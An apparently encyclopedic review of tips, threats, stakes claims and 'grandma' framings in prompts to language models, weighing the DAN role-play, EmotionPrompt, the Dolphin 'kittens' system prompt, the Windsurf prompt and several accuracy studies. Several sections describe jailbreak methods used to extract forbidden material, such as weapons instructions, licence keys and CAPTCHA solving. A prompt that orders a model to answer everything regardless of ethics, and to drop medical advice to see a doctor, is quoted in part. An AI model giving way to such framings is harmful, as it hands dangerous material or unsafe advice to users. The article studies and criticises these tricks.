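# Tips, threats and emotional appeals in prompts to language models

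## How the tricks began in 2023

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to answer. From early 2023 on, users of ChatGPT and its rivals shared the advice that a prompt works better if it includes an offer of money, a threat, a plea or a sentimental story. Most of these tricks fall into four kinds. In a tip prompt, the user promises the model a reward for a good answer, as in "I will tip $200". In a threat prompt, the user warns that the model or someone else will be harmed if the model refuses or answers badly. An early example is "or you will DIE". In a stakes prompt, the user says that something important to them depends on the answer, and the best-known example is "This is very important to my career". In a grandma framing, the user asks the model to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story that contains something the model would normally decline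 to provide.

People credited these additions with different benefits. Some wanted fewer refusals, where the model declines to do what the user asked. Others reported longer or more accurate answers, and users later hoped for more persistence in long jobs such as programming. People often confused these benefits with one another, but a longer answer can be just as wrong as a short one, and persuading a model not to refuse does not make it better at arithmetic.

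### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of human writing until it predicts the next word well. In that writing, answers tend to follow questions and insults tend to follow insults, and the model's predictions follow the same patterns. Developers then use example conversations and human ratings to train the model to follow instructions and refuse some of them. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) listed some of what OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had trained the chatbot to avoid at the time, including controversial opinions, stereotypes and help with crimes. A refusal learned this way depends on how the request looks, so the same request in an unfamiliar form may get through. A developer who builds a product on such a model can also write a system prompt, a set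 of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user usually never sees.

The answers also vary from one try to the next. At each step the model gives every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment) a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random. The probability of word i is usually exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all the candidates, where T, the "temperature", sets how often less likely words are drawn. Near T = 0 the software almost always picks the top-scoring word. At 0.7, a common setting, it regularly picks less likely words, and one different word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

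Chance alone can produce anecdotes in which a threat seems to work. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and a user asks it once plainly and once with a threat. Even if the threat has no effect, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the plain version fails and the threatening version succeeds. The reverse is equally likely, but people are less likely to share it.

### DAN and the first threats

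The first threat to become famous grew out of a role-play game. In December 2022, a 22-year-old college student who gave reporters only his first name, Walker, posted a prompt on Reddit that contained no threat. It told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character exempt from the usual rules. According to The Washington Post, some users found within days that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole, rewrote the prompt until it worked again, and numbered the new versions like software releases.

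DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February 2023, according to Business Insider's *Reddit users have created a ChatGPT alter-ego*. Its creator, the Reddit user SessionGloomy, had added a points game. ChatGPT started with 35 points (the post called them tokens), lost 4 for every refusal, and would "die" when it ran out, after nine refusals. SessionGloomy wrote that this seemed to scare DAN "into submission". The next day a Twitter user's post about the game drew almost 7,300 likes, according to Know Your Meme, and news coverage followed.

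CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) describes a small trial of the DAN prompt. ChatGPT declined to give reasons why Donald Trump was a positive role model when it answered as itself, but gave them as DAN. As DAN it also wrote a violent haiku, then declined to make the poem more violent, and after a few questions it returned to its ordinary refusals. CNBC concluded that the trick worked "sporadically at best". In the Reddit thread, some users complained that it did nothing for them, while another thought it crazy that people had to "bully" an AI to make it useful.

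Even the successes do not show that the threat was responsible. Walker's original had got ChatGPT to break its rules with role-play alone. DAN 5.0 kept the role-play and added the points game, and neither CNBC nor the Post reported a side-by-side test of the two. ChatGPT was also changing, as OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating its model weekly. If a new prompt worked where an old one had failed, the reason might be the threat, new wording that the latest training had not covered, or luck.

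The threat was empty, because users had no power to shut ChatGPT down. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, described the model to The Washington Post as looking up the most likely next word. By his account, the model responds to a death threat by sounding frightened and complying because that is a plausible reply. This explanation doesn't require the model to feel fear, and it doesn't predict whether the compliant reply will be correct.

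Threats soon turned up in a more workaday setting. In March 2023 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside programmers, who could now write their own system prompts. The data scientist Max Woolf was trying to make a chatbot imitate GLaDOS, the homicidal computer of the *Portal* video games, while obeying a long list of constraints. He added "or you will DIE" to its rules, and by his own account the bot then behaved flawlessly. Woolf was not trying to extract anything forbidden. He wanted a program to do as it was told, which is a much more ordinary wish, and one that a great many programmers shared. (He returned to the question in early 2024 with an actual experiment.)

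Riley Goodside, one of the first people to hold the job title of prompt engineer, had a similar experience with Google's chatbot, then called Bard. According to *Emotion Prompting* (Taylor, 2024), he could get Bard to reply reliably in JSON, a data format that programs can read, only by threatening to kill someone. A person can easily check whether a reply is in the right format, but neither story includes a count of how often the plain instruction worked over repeated tries.

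### The grandma framing

In April 2023 a gentler trick spread. Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI* traced one example to a post on the social network Mastodon. A user of the chat platform Discord had asked its bot, Clyde, which ran on OpenAI's technology, to play a dead grandmother who used to work in a weapons factory and talk about it at bedtime. Clyde answered in character, with endearments, and gave information it should have withheld. Gizmodo's reprint includes posts from 19 April in which other users share variations. The OECD's register of AI incidents has an entry with the same date, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), which lists weapons, illegal drugs and malicious software among the subjects.

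Discord had already warned that Clyde was "experimental" and might produce harmful content. In *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*, written the day after those posts, Raicu noted how many companies were calling their chatbots experimental and wondered whether they believed the word itself would protect them.

The grandma framing often appears in the same lists as threats and tips, presumably because it appeals to emotion, but it changes a different part of the prompt. A threat leaves the request as it is and adds a consequence for refusing. The grandma framing puts the request inside a story, where the forbidden material becomes a line of dialogue in a tender scene. The grief may not even be necessary. Kotaku also describes a user who asked Clyde for an episode of a television cartoon on the same forbidden subject, without a dead relative. Clyde refused at first, then complied when the user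 added a plot detail that made the characters sound more responsible. This is a single case, but it suggests that the trick works because of the story, and in that respect the grandma framing is more like Walker's original DAN than the points game.

By June the framing had reached other products. The Decoder's *Apparently ChatGTP and Google Bard can generate Windows keys* described how a Twitter user got the chatbots to recite Windows licence keys as a bedtime story. The article cautioned that the keys may have been generic ones, with restricted features and no online activation. Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* (2023) reported that in the autumn a user of X got Microsoft's Bing Chat to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by changing the story that accompanied the picture.

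### EmotionPrompt

Until the summer of 2023, the evidence that these tricks worked consisted of screenshots. The first academic support came from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. The team, which included researchers from Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote eleven short additions to go after an ordinary prompt and named the method EmotionPrompt. One was the sentence about the user's career, and a longer one also mentioned the career. The rest included a request for a confidence score, the question "Are you sure?", and encouragement such as "Take pride in your work and give it your best". None offered money, and the closest to a threat was "You'd better be sure". Most of the eleven are therefore not stakes prompts, though people later cited the paper as if they were.

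Li and colleagues tested the additions on six models: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, BLOOM, Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used 45 tasks from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Twenty-four were simple tasks from Instruction Induction, such as giving the plural of a word or adding two numbers. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection meant to be too hard for most models at the time. The main result was a relative improvement of 8.00% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench over the same prompts without the additions.

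The 115% gain on BIG-Bench looks large because a relative gain divides the improvement by the starting score, and the starting scores were tiny. The paper used a scale on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. With the most favourable addition, Llama 2 rose from 0.06 to 2.05 on that scale. That is a relative gain of more than 3,000%, but an improvement of only about two points, which left the model still close to random guessing.

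The headline figures come from the averages over all six models. "Machine-written" here means that a language model wrote the basic prompt, using a method called APE.

| Benchmark and basic prompt | Baseline | Average of the 11 additions | Best of the 11 | Relative gain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
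| Instruction Induction, human-written, with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written, with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17% |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 213% |

The paper does not explain how it calculated its headline figures, but the four Instruction Induction gains in the last column average 8.0%, and the two BIG-Bench gains, 17% and 213%, average 115%. The 213% gain comes from machine-written prompts that initially scored only 2.39 out of 100. With the human-written prompts, which initially scored far better, a typical addition changed the BIG-Bench score by less than half a point and the Instruction Induction score by a third of a percentage point.

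Both headline results also depend on choosing the best of eleven sentences after seeing the scores, which produces gains by itself. If eleven useless sentences gave scores that varied independently around the baseline with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would land about 3 points above it on average. The team ran ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.7, so their scores did vary by chance. A user who adds the career sentence to a prompt can't choose the best of eleven afterwards. The ranking also changed between benchmarks, with the career sentence coming top on Instruction Induction but doing poorly on BIG-Bench.

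The effect also varied by model. On Instruction Induction with human-written prompts and no examples, the additions, on average, raised the scores of Vicuna, Llama 2 and ChatGPT and lowered those of the other three models. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, fell from 80.75% to an average of 78.96%, though it scored 81.60% with its best addition. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of consistent improvement on all models.

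Li and colleagues also tested the additions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. On average, they raised ChatGPT's share of true answers from 75% to 80% and its share of informative answers from 53% to 68%. Vicuna's share of true answers also rose, from 77% to 82%, but its share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%, and an answer that gives no information can still count as true.

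The team used human raters for tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a poem. GPT-4 produced two answers to each of 30 questions, one from the plain prompt and one from an EmotionPrompt version. 106 participants, nearly all of them students, rated both answers from 1 to 5 on performance, truthfulness and responsibility. The EmotionPrompt answers scored 10.9% higher on average and did worse on only two questions. In one of those, GPT-4 had replaced cautious wording with definite terms such as "completely" and "will not", which the paper attributed to phrases about importance and being sure.

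The rating study is the more persuasive half of the paper, but thirty pairs is a small sample when each answer is a single random draw, and the paper reports high variance in the ratings. Also, only answers with illustrative examples could get the top performance mark, which favours fuller answers over merely correct ones.

The Decoder wrote up the method under the heading "Play with LLM's emotions to boost performance". Newer models have long since replaced all six that the team tested, but years later *Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, still took the team's reported gains of 8 to 115% as the claim to test.

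### Why it seemed plausible

Li and colleagues had drawn their sentences from theories of human motivation, such as the idea that people who believe in their own abilities try harder. They acknowledged that psychologists find emotions can influence people's behaviour and attitudes, but not that an emotional nudge simply makes people reason better, so the model would be outdoing the humans it had learned from. The team also measured how much each word of a prompt contributed to a model's output, and found that positive words such as "success" contributed heavily. This shows that the words influenced the output, but not that they improved it. The model they examined, Flan-T5-Large, also gained the least from the added sentences of the six tested.

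People who believed the tricks worked mostly preferred a simpler explanation that didn't assume models have a psychology. People who write that a life or a career depends on something are often writing legal filings, medical notes or code for critical systems, and the text around such phrases tends to be thorough. A model that continues text as a human would might therefore respond to a high-stakes prompt with similar care. *The Embarrassingly Effective Science of Emotional AI Prompting*, a newsletter essay, states this as established fact and adds that human ratings during training strengthen the association. Taylor argued more loosely that models have learned from people to act on emotional cues. He reported that a line about losing his job made blog posts 13% longer, but this measured only their length.

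This hypothesis is reasonable and fits what everyone agrees on about how models learn, but it can predict almost anything. Desperate pleas also appear in forum posts the night before a deadline, where the replies are hasty, and death threats are more common in thrillers than in engineering manuals. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the researcher Nathan Bos uses the same reasoning to recommend courtesy. He suggests that polite wording may lead a model towards the more credible parts of its training text, and snarky wording towards something like an argument on Reddit. By that reasoning, a threat should make answers worse. Only measurement can show which associations have more effect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested emotional sentences placed before benchmark questions and found that accuracy usually changed very little in either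 direction.

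## Tipping goes viral and the kittens prompt appears, December 2023 to February 2024

### A joke about tipping

Tipping, which EmotionPrompt had left out, became popular because of a post on X. On 28 November 2023 the programmer Theia Vogel, who posts there as thebes (@voooooogel), joked that ChatGPT had asked for a tip for checking some code. Another user, Abram Jackson, wondered whether a tip would improve ChatGPT's work, and Vogel decided to test this.

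The request was for the code of a simple convnet, a kind of neural network used mostly on images. Vogel ended it in one of three ways: "I won't tip, by the way", an offer of $20 for a perfect solution, or an offer of $200. Vogel collected five answers to each version and averaged their lengths. As Mauran reported for Mashable in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, answers were 11% longer than average with the $200 offer, 6% longer with the $20 offer and 2% shorter with no tip. (The "average" must come from a separate, plain request, because deviations from the mean of the three versions would cancel out, and these don't.)

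Vogel posted the results on 1 December, and the press covered them within days. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* called the thread "a new study" and mentioned accuracy in its headline, although Vogel had measured only length. The article noted that ChatGPT never mentioned the tip unprompted and declined it when Vogel brought it up. When Mauran offered a $200 tip on two questions, ChatGPT wrote more about the former congressman George Santos and gave two lists of the year's best films instead of one.

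Vogel told Mauran that one would expect tips to have some effect on a base model, which has learned only to continue text, because tips probably go with longer answers in places like bitcoin forums. Vogel was surprised that the effect was so large and that OpenAI's later training with human feedback had not erased it.

Chance could easily explain the 11% gap in length if repeated answers to the same request vary with a standard deviation of 15%. The average of five answers would then have a standard error of 15/√5, or about 6.7%, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 9.5%. Neither Mashable nor Windows Central reported how much the individual answers varied.

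### Longer answers and better answers

The effect, if real, was on length. Many users at the time complained that GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model, was lazy about programming. Length was a reasonable measure for that complaint, because a longer answer might have been a more complete program. But answers can also be longer because they contain comments, caveats and explanations that nobody asked for, and a length count doesn't distinguish these from additional code.

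A longer answer to a factual question can be more likely to contain an error. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten statements has about a 60% chance of being free of errors (0.95 to the power of 10), and one with eleven has about a 57% chance. The longer answer may still be more useful if the user needed the eleventh statement, but someone has to read and check the answers to find out.

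### The kittens prompt

By the end of December 2023, Eric Hartford had put both the offer of a tip and a threat to kill kittens into a system prompt. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* describes Hartford as a former Microsoft software engineer who had been releasing "uncensored" language models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had paid for the computing behind one of his projects, Dolphin.

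An uncensored model, in this sense, is one whose maker has tried to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Hartford explained his method in *Uncensored Models*. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, often train them on example conversations generated by ChatGPT. Some of those examples are refusals, from which the new model learns when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford deletes the refusals and "biased" answers he can find, then trains the model on the rest as usual. He argued that novelists need to write villains, that cultures differ in what they consider acceptable, and that software on his own computer should do what he wants. One reader asked how he could identify a biased answer without applying his own bias.

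On 8 December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, and Hartford began training a Dolphin version of it the next day. In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford wrote that he had planned a further round of training to make the model more compliant, but found it "quite uncensored out of the gate". He still wrote a system prompt to make it as compliant as possible, and credited "some research and tweets" as the inspiration.

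In the prompt, Hartford tells the model that it is Dolphin, that it is uncensored, and that it must answer every question fully, whatever it thinks of the ethics or legality. Hartford then adds that Dolphin and its mother will receive a $2,000 tip each time it obeys, and that a kitten will die horribly each time it resists, argues, moralises or evades. The prompt ends with "Save the kittens." Hartford reported that the prompt made the model "over-the-top uncensored".

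The prompt also made the model talk about kittens. Hartford gave an example in which Dolphin ended an answer by confirming that no kitten had been harmed and that its own mother had received her $2,000. He was already preparing new training data for the next major version, Dolphin 3.0, and hoped the data would teach the model what a system prompt is for and reduce such remarks. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin System Messages* (2023), the project's public collection of prompts, warns in its description that the model "sometimes randomly expresses concern for the kittens".

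Other people added their own versions to the collection. One kept the kittens but told the model never to mention saving them. Another said that a human being, rather than a kitten, would be executed each time the model failed to answer, and a third threatened only the model's reputation. A version for medical questions kept the tip and the kittens, and told the model never to suggest seeing a doctor. That version is more worrying, since a model doesn't gain medical knowledge by dropping its disclaimers. By 25 January 2024, c00100011 (2024) had reused the prompt with another model in *microsoft phi-2 (dolphin version)*, a profile shared with users of the chat program Open WebUI.

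None of this shows that the kittens prompt had any effect. Hartford had already trained the model not to refuse, and he said it rarely did. Months earlier, 404 Media had asked dangerous questions of an older Dolphin model built on a different base model. That model gave warnings at first but complied when the reporter insisted, without the kittens prompt.

The training did not remove every refusal, so the prompt could still have an effect. In *Dolphin 2.6 Mistral 7b*, the description of a smaller model in the series, Hartford wrote that users "still might need to encourage it" through the system prompt, and gave the kittens prompt as his example. Users reported mixed results. When a reader of Hartford's blog complained of a refusal, he replied that the underlying model still had its opinions and that a system prompt was necessary. The reader answered that they had used the one with the tip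 and the kittens.

In *Is this really uncensored*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, another user pasted the prompt into the chat box and received a refusal that cited the safety of "innocent bystanders and kittens". This user later realised that the text belonged in the system prompt and expected it to work there. The placement of the instructions may therefore matter more than the threats in them. A fair test would put the same questions to the same model with no system prompt, with the plain orders alone, and with the orders plus the tip or the kittens. Hartford reported no such comparison, so the plain orders are at least as good an explanation for the prompt's success as the tip or the kittens.

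### Twenty-six rules and a 45% figure

At the end of December, the academic paper *Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) recommended tipping as one of its 26 rules for writing prompts. Most of the rules were ordinary advice, such as giving examples, naming the intended audience and breaking a hard task into steps. Rule 6 was to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" and rule 10 was to include the phrase "You will be penalized".

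The team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI tested each rule on 20 hand-picked questions. Each model answered each question once with the rule and once without it, and human evaluators compared the two answers. The paper calls the improvement in answer quality on fairly simple questions "boosting" and accuracy on harder questions that require reasoning "correctness". Averaged over the rules, GPT-4's answers improved by 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy.

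The most widely repeated number was 45%, for tipping. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* highlighted it next to Vogel's result and reported that the researchers had measured accuracy. The 45% was probably a boosting score, which seems to be the share of questions on which evaluators judged the answer improved. For tipping, that would be nine questions out of 20. Bsharat and colleagues define boosting as a percentage increase in quality, which makes it sound as if answers became 45% better. But they also write that one rule improved every question it was applied to, and a critic of the paper gives that rule's score as 100%.

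Nine out of 20 is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 26% to 66%. The result's meaning also depends on how often the evaluators preferred the answer without the tip. Nine wins for the tipped answer would be impressive if evaluators could call a draw and the plain answer never won, but slightly below chance if they had to choose a winner every time, because two equally good answers would each win about half the comparisons.

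The judging was also open to bias. Bsharat and colleagues don't identify the evaluators or say whether those evaluators knew which answer came from the improved prompt. They concede that the set of questions was limited and that other evaluators might reach different results. In *Numerous egregious issues with this paper*, a complaint posted with the project's code, the pseudonymous user wemoveon2 asked who had judged the answers, whether they had judged blind, and where the baseline answers were. The same user pointed out that the prompts for rule 1, which tells people to drop polite phrases, were all still polite. A pseudonymous complaint doesn't prove the results wrong, but its questions are worth asking of a paper that reported benefits from practically every rule it tried.

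### Tips on questions with known answers

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), of the University of Southern California, studied how much small changes in a prompt alter the labels that a model gives to data. They included tips because of Vogel's post. They used 11 tasks with known answers, so no human had to judge the responses. Most were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, a tweet sarcastic, a comment toxic or a film review positive. One task was mathematical word problems.

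They tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, and Meta's open model Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They set the temperature to 0 to keep randomness out of the answers. Each model gave 11,000 answers for each version of the prompt. The table shows the percentage that were correct.

| Added to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
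|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| "Thank you." | 43.1 | 56.5 | 64.4 | 78.0 |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 tip | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Tipping made practically no difference for GPT-3.5. It scored slightly lower with each of the four offers than with the plain prompt, and only a tenth of a percentage point higher with a $1,000 offer than with a refusal to tip. The two larger Llama models did worse as the offer rose. With a $1,000 offer, the largest scored eight points lower than with the plain prompt, and also lower than with a refusal to tip.

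The smallest Llama was the exception, gaining almost 11 points from a $10 tip. But it also gained nearly eight points when Salinas and Morstatter rephrased the question as a command without offering money. They concluded that larger models are less affected by irrelevant words.

Salinas and Morstatter also tried several popular jailbreaks, prompts meant to stop a model refusing. Two of them, elaborate role-plays in the style of DAN, backfired on GPT-3.5. It failed to give a usable answer about 90% of the time, mostly because it refused, even though the questions were harmless. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to reject those particular prompts.

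These results don't contradict Vogel's, because a choice between "funny" and "not funny" leaves no room for a longer answer, and GPT-4 Turbo wasn't among the models tested. But the results do weaken the claim in the headlines that a tip makes a model more accurate.

### How chance makes believers

Salinas and Morstatter also found that adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's 11,000 answers. Its accuracy moved by no more than 0.2 points, so the answers that improved and those that got worse must have nearly cancelled out. Someone who added a tip and saw a wrong answer become right might credit the tip with motivating the model, even though a change as trivial as a space can also alter answers.

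Even a useless trick can produce such stories. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time, with or without the trick, and 1,000 people each ask once plainly and once with the trick. On average, 240 of them (0.4 × 0.6 × 1,000) will get a wrong answer to the plain prompt and a right one with the trick. Another 240 will see the reverse, and 520 will see no change. If one in ten of the first group posts about it, but only one in a hundred of the second, readers will see 24 reports of success and two or three of failure.

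Now suppose the trick does help, and raises the success rate from 60% to 65%. Then 0.4 × 0.65 × 1,000, or 260, people would see failure turn into success, compared with 240 if the trick had no effect. Nobody could tell the difference on social media, so a thread full of sincere testimonials is about what one should expect whether the trick works or not.

### Two hundred characters

Max Woolf, who had used the threat "or you will DIE" to control a chatbot in 2023, had also published a demonstration in which offering a tip in the system prompt seemed to make ChatGPT behave as instructed. A commenter on the forum Hacker News objected that nobody could quantify such an effect. In February 2024 Woolf tried to measure it on his blog, minimaxir, and admitted to "a strong hunch" that tipping worked.

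Because a longer answer proved little, Woolf set a target length instead. He asked GPT-3.5 for a story exactly 200 characters long about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. This is hard for a language model, which produces text in fragments of varying length and can't easily count characters. Without a limit, the stories averaged 1,834 characters.

He generated 100 stories for each version of the prompt and scored them by mean squared error, the average of (length − 200)², so a miss of 100 characters counts four times as much as a miss of 50. He then tried nine rewards and nine threats, one at a time. The rewards included $500, a $100,000 bonus, world peace, entry into Heaven, and a proud mother. The threats included fines, job loss, abandonment by friends, and death, written both in ordinary type and in capitals.

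World peace did best among the rewards. Among the threats, a $1,000 fine and death in capitals did well, and death did much better in capitals than in lower case. The proud mother had no useful effect, although the Dolphin prompt also invokes the model's mother. But the measure is sensitive to a few very long stories. One story of 700 characters among 100 adds 2,500 to the score, as much as if every story had missed the target length by 50 characters.

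Woolf also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the full distribution of lengths under each incentive with the distribution under the plain prompt. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the incentive had no effect. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Most of Woolf's p-values were far higher. A few were below 0.05, but he was right not to rely on them, because with 18 useless incentives and independent tests, there would be about a 60% chance of getting at least one such value by luck.

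He then combined the incentives. Including "none" as an option on each side gave 100 pairings. He generated 30 stories for each pairing, then 200 new ones for each of the best six. Using new stories guards against the selection effect that had inflated EmotionPrompt's best-of-eleven scores. The best pairing promised the model true love if it met the constraints and told it that all its friends would leave if it failed. Stories from all six pairings came closer to 200 characters on average, though some still ran far too long.

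A second experiment tested quality. GPT-4 wrote a short news article under each of the 100 pairings, then judged each article in the role of an editor at The New York Times. The score was the probability, as a percentage, that the judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the article needed no edits. This time the scores showed no pattern. The top score, 95, went to the proud mother combined with the lost job, both of which had done poorly in the first experiment. One of the best articles came from the prompt with no incentive. With only one article per pairing, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

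Woolf called the question "currently inconclusive". He still thought there was "definitely a pattern" somewhere, but said he would need new experiments with larger samples. Researchers at the Wharton School ran larger tests in 2025.

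## Threats in a product and on a stage, and larger tests of accuracy, 2025 to 2026

### The Windsurf prompt

A year after Woolf's experiments, the same kind of prompt turned up in a commercial product, Codeium's code editor Windsurf, which has a built-in AI assistant. In February 2025 the programmer Simon Willison heard that Windsurf contained a quirky prompt, so he installed the editor and searched one of its program files for the word "cancer".

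The text he found, which Willison published in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, casts the model as a skilled coder who "desperately needs money" for a mother's cancer treatment. In the prompt, Codeium, a "megacorp", kindly lets the coder pose as an AI that helps with programming. The coder's predecessor was killed for not validating their own work. If the coder does a good job without making unnecessary changes, Codeium will pay $1 billion.

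These four sentences combine a stakes prompt, a threat, a tip and a role-play. They also include two sensible instructions, to check the work and to avoid changes nobody asked for. Either instruction could improve a program without the story about the sick mother.

Willison's raw search output, posted as *Windsurf prompt* under the username simonw, shows the passage among other prompts and scraps of code. It proves that Codeium shipped the text to users' computers, but not that the editor ever sent it to a model. Andy Zhang, a Windsurf engineer, said the prompt was "purely for r&d" and that neither Cascade, the editor's assistant, nor anything else in production used it. Willison had assumed that recent models no longer needed this kind of prompting, and wondered whether Codeium had test results showing otherwise. Zhang mentioned none in the reply Willison quoted.

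### Brin's remark

Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google, endorsed this lore at a live recording of the *All-In* podcast in Miami on 20 May 2025. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, one of the hosts described asking Google's Gemini how many drivers had died in Formula One per decade, and then per mile driven. The host said he gets "sassy" with Gemini and that this "kind of works".

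Brin agreed and went further. Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* quotes him as saying that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", for example with physical violence. He said people don't talk about this much because they feel weird about it, and gave kidnapping as an example of a threat. A photo caption in the same article repeated the advice, with the words "apparently, it works".

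Brin offered no data and didn't name a model, a task or an experiment. He introduced the kidnapping threat with the word "historically", so he may have been thinking of older models. But people understandably took him seriously, since earlier in the conversation he had described working closely on the training of Google's models and running small experiments of his own.

The host's story is weak evidence that threats work. Gemini suggested including practice miles, as MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* also noted, and by the host's account it then assumed 100 of them for every mile on the track. The resulting death rate depends heavily on that assumption, and nobody on stage knew whether a polite request would have produced a better or worse estimate.

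### The Wharton test

A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested Brin's claim within months. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, used five models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini.

The questions came from two hard benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field score about 65% on it, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with unrestricted use of the web. The group took 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options, so guessing would gain little.

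The prompt had nine versions, including a baseline that added nothing. Two offered a tip, one of $1,000 and the other of a trillion dollars. Three made one threat each if the model got the answer wrong: to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR. One used the career sentence from EmotionPrompt. Another was a mock email from "Dan" to "Ethan", warning that the model would have to be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The last was the Windsurf prompt, reworded so that Wharton paid the billion dollars and the expert answered academic questions instead of writing code.

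Each model answered each question 25 times under each version, at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of about 335,000 answers. On average, neither threats nor tips made a meaningful difference.

Meincke and colleagues did find some statistically significant differences in individual comparisons. They tested eight additions on five models, which gave 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark. If the additions had no effect, about two of every 40 comparisons would still appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The group found five significant differences on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, so the additions did sometimes have a real effect. But 14 of these 15 differences came from the two Gemini models, and some were drops in accuracy. The mock email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because the models responded to the email instead of answering the question.

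The one notable success was the cancer prompt, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly ten percentage points. Meincke and colleagues considered this a quirk of that model, since the other models showed nothing similar. The prompt also mentions validating one's own work, and the study didn't test that reminder without the mention of cancer, so we can't tell which part helped.

The career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on GPQA by 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.5. A test with that precision would probably have detected a general improvement of five points, so the null result is evidence against one that large. It could easily have missed an improvement of one point, though Brin presumably meant a larger one.

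### Large swings on single questions

The prompts changed success rates on individual questions much more than they changed the averages. On GPQA, adding one of the prompts raised the success rate on some questions by up to 36 percentage points and lowered it on others by up to 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest loss was 35.

These swings cancel out, so the average shows no effect. Suppose a threat raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on ten questions out of 100, lowers it by 30 on ten others, and leaves the remaining 80 unchanged. The average change is zero, but someone who asks one of the first ten questions will see a large improvement and can reproduce it.

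Some of the swings may also be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its score over 25 tries has a standard error of 10 points, and the difference between two such scores has one of about 14. A gap of 36 points or more would then appear by chance in 1% to 2% of comparisons. GPQA alone provided 7,920 comparisons of a single question with and without an addition (198 questions, eight additions, five models). Many of those questions were probably too easy or too hard to vary so much, but a few gaps of this size would be unsurprising even if no addition had any effect.

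To benefit from the real swings in accuracy, a user would need to know in advance which questions a threat helps, but Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict this. The user could ask a question 25 times with the threat and 25 times without it, but would need the correct answer to tell which version did better, and would then have no reason to ask the model. Using the same threat on every question doesn't work either, because it lowers accuracy on some questions while raising it on others.

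These findings all concern accuracy, but *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) had reported in July that human persuasion techniques did change how often GPT-4o-mini complied with requests it should refuse.

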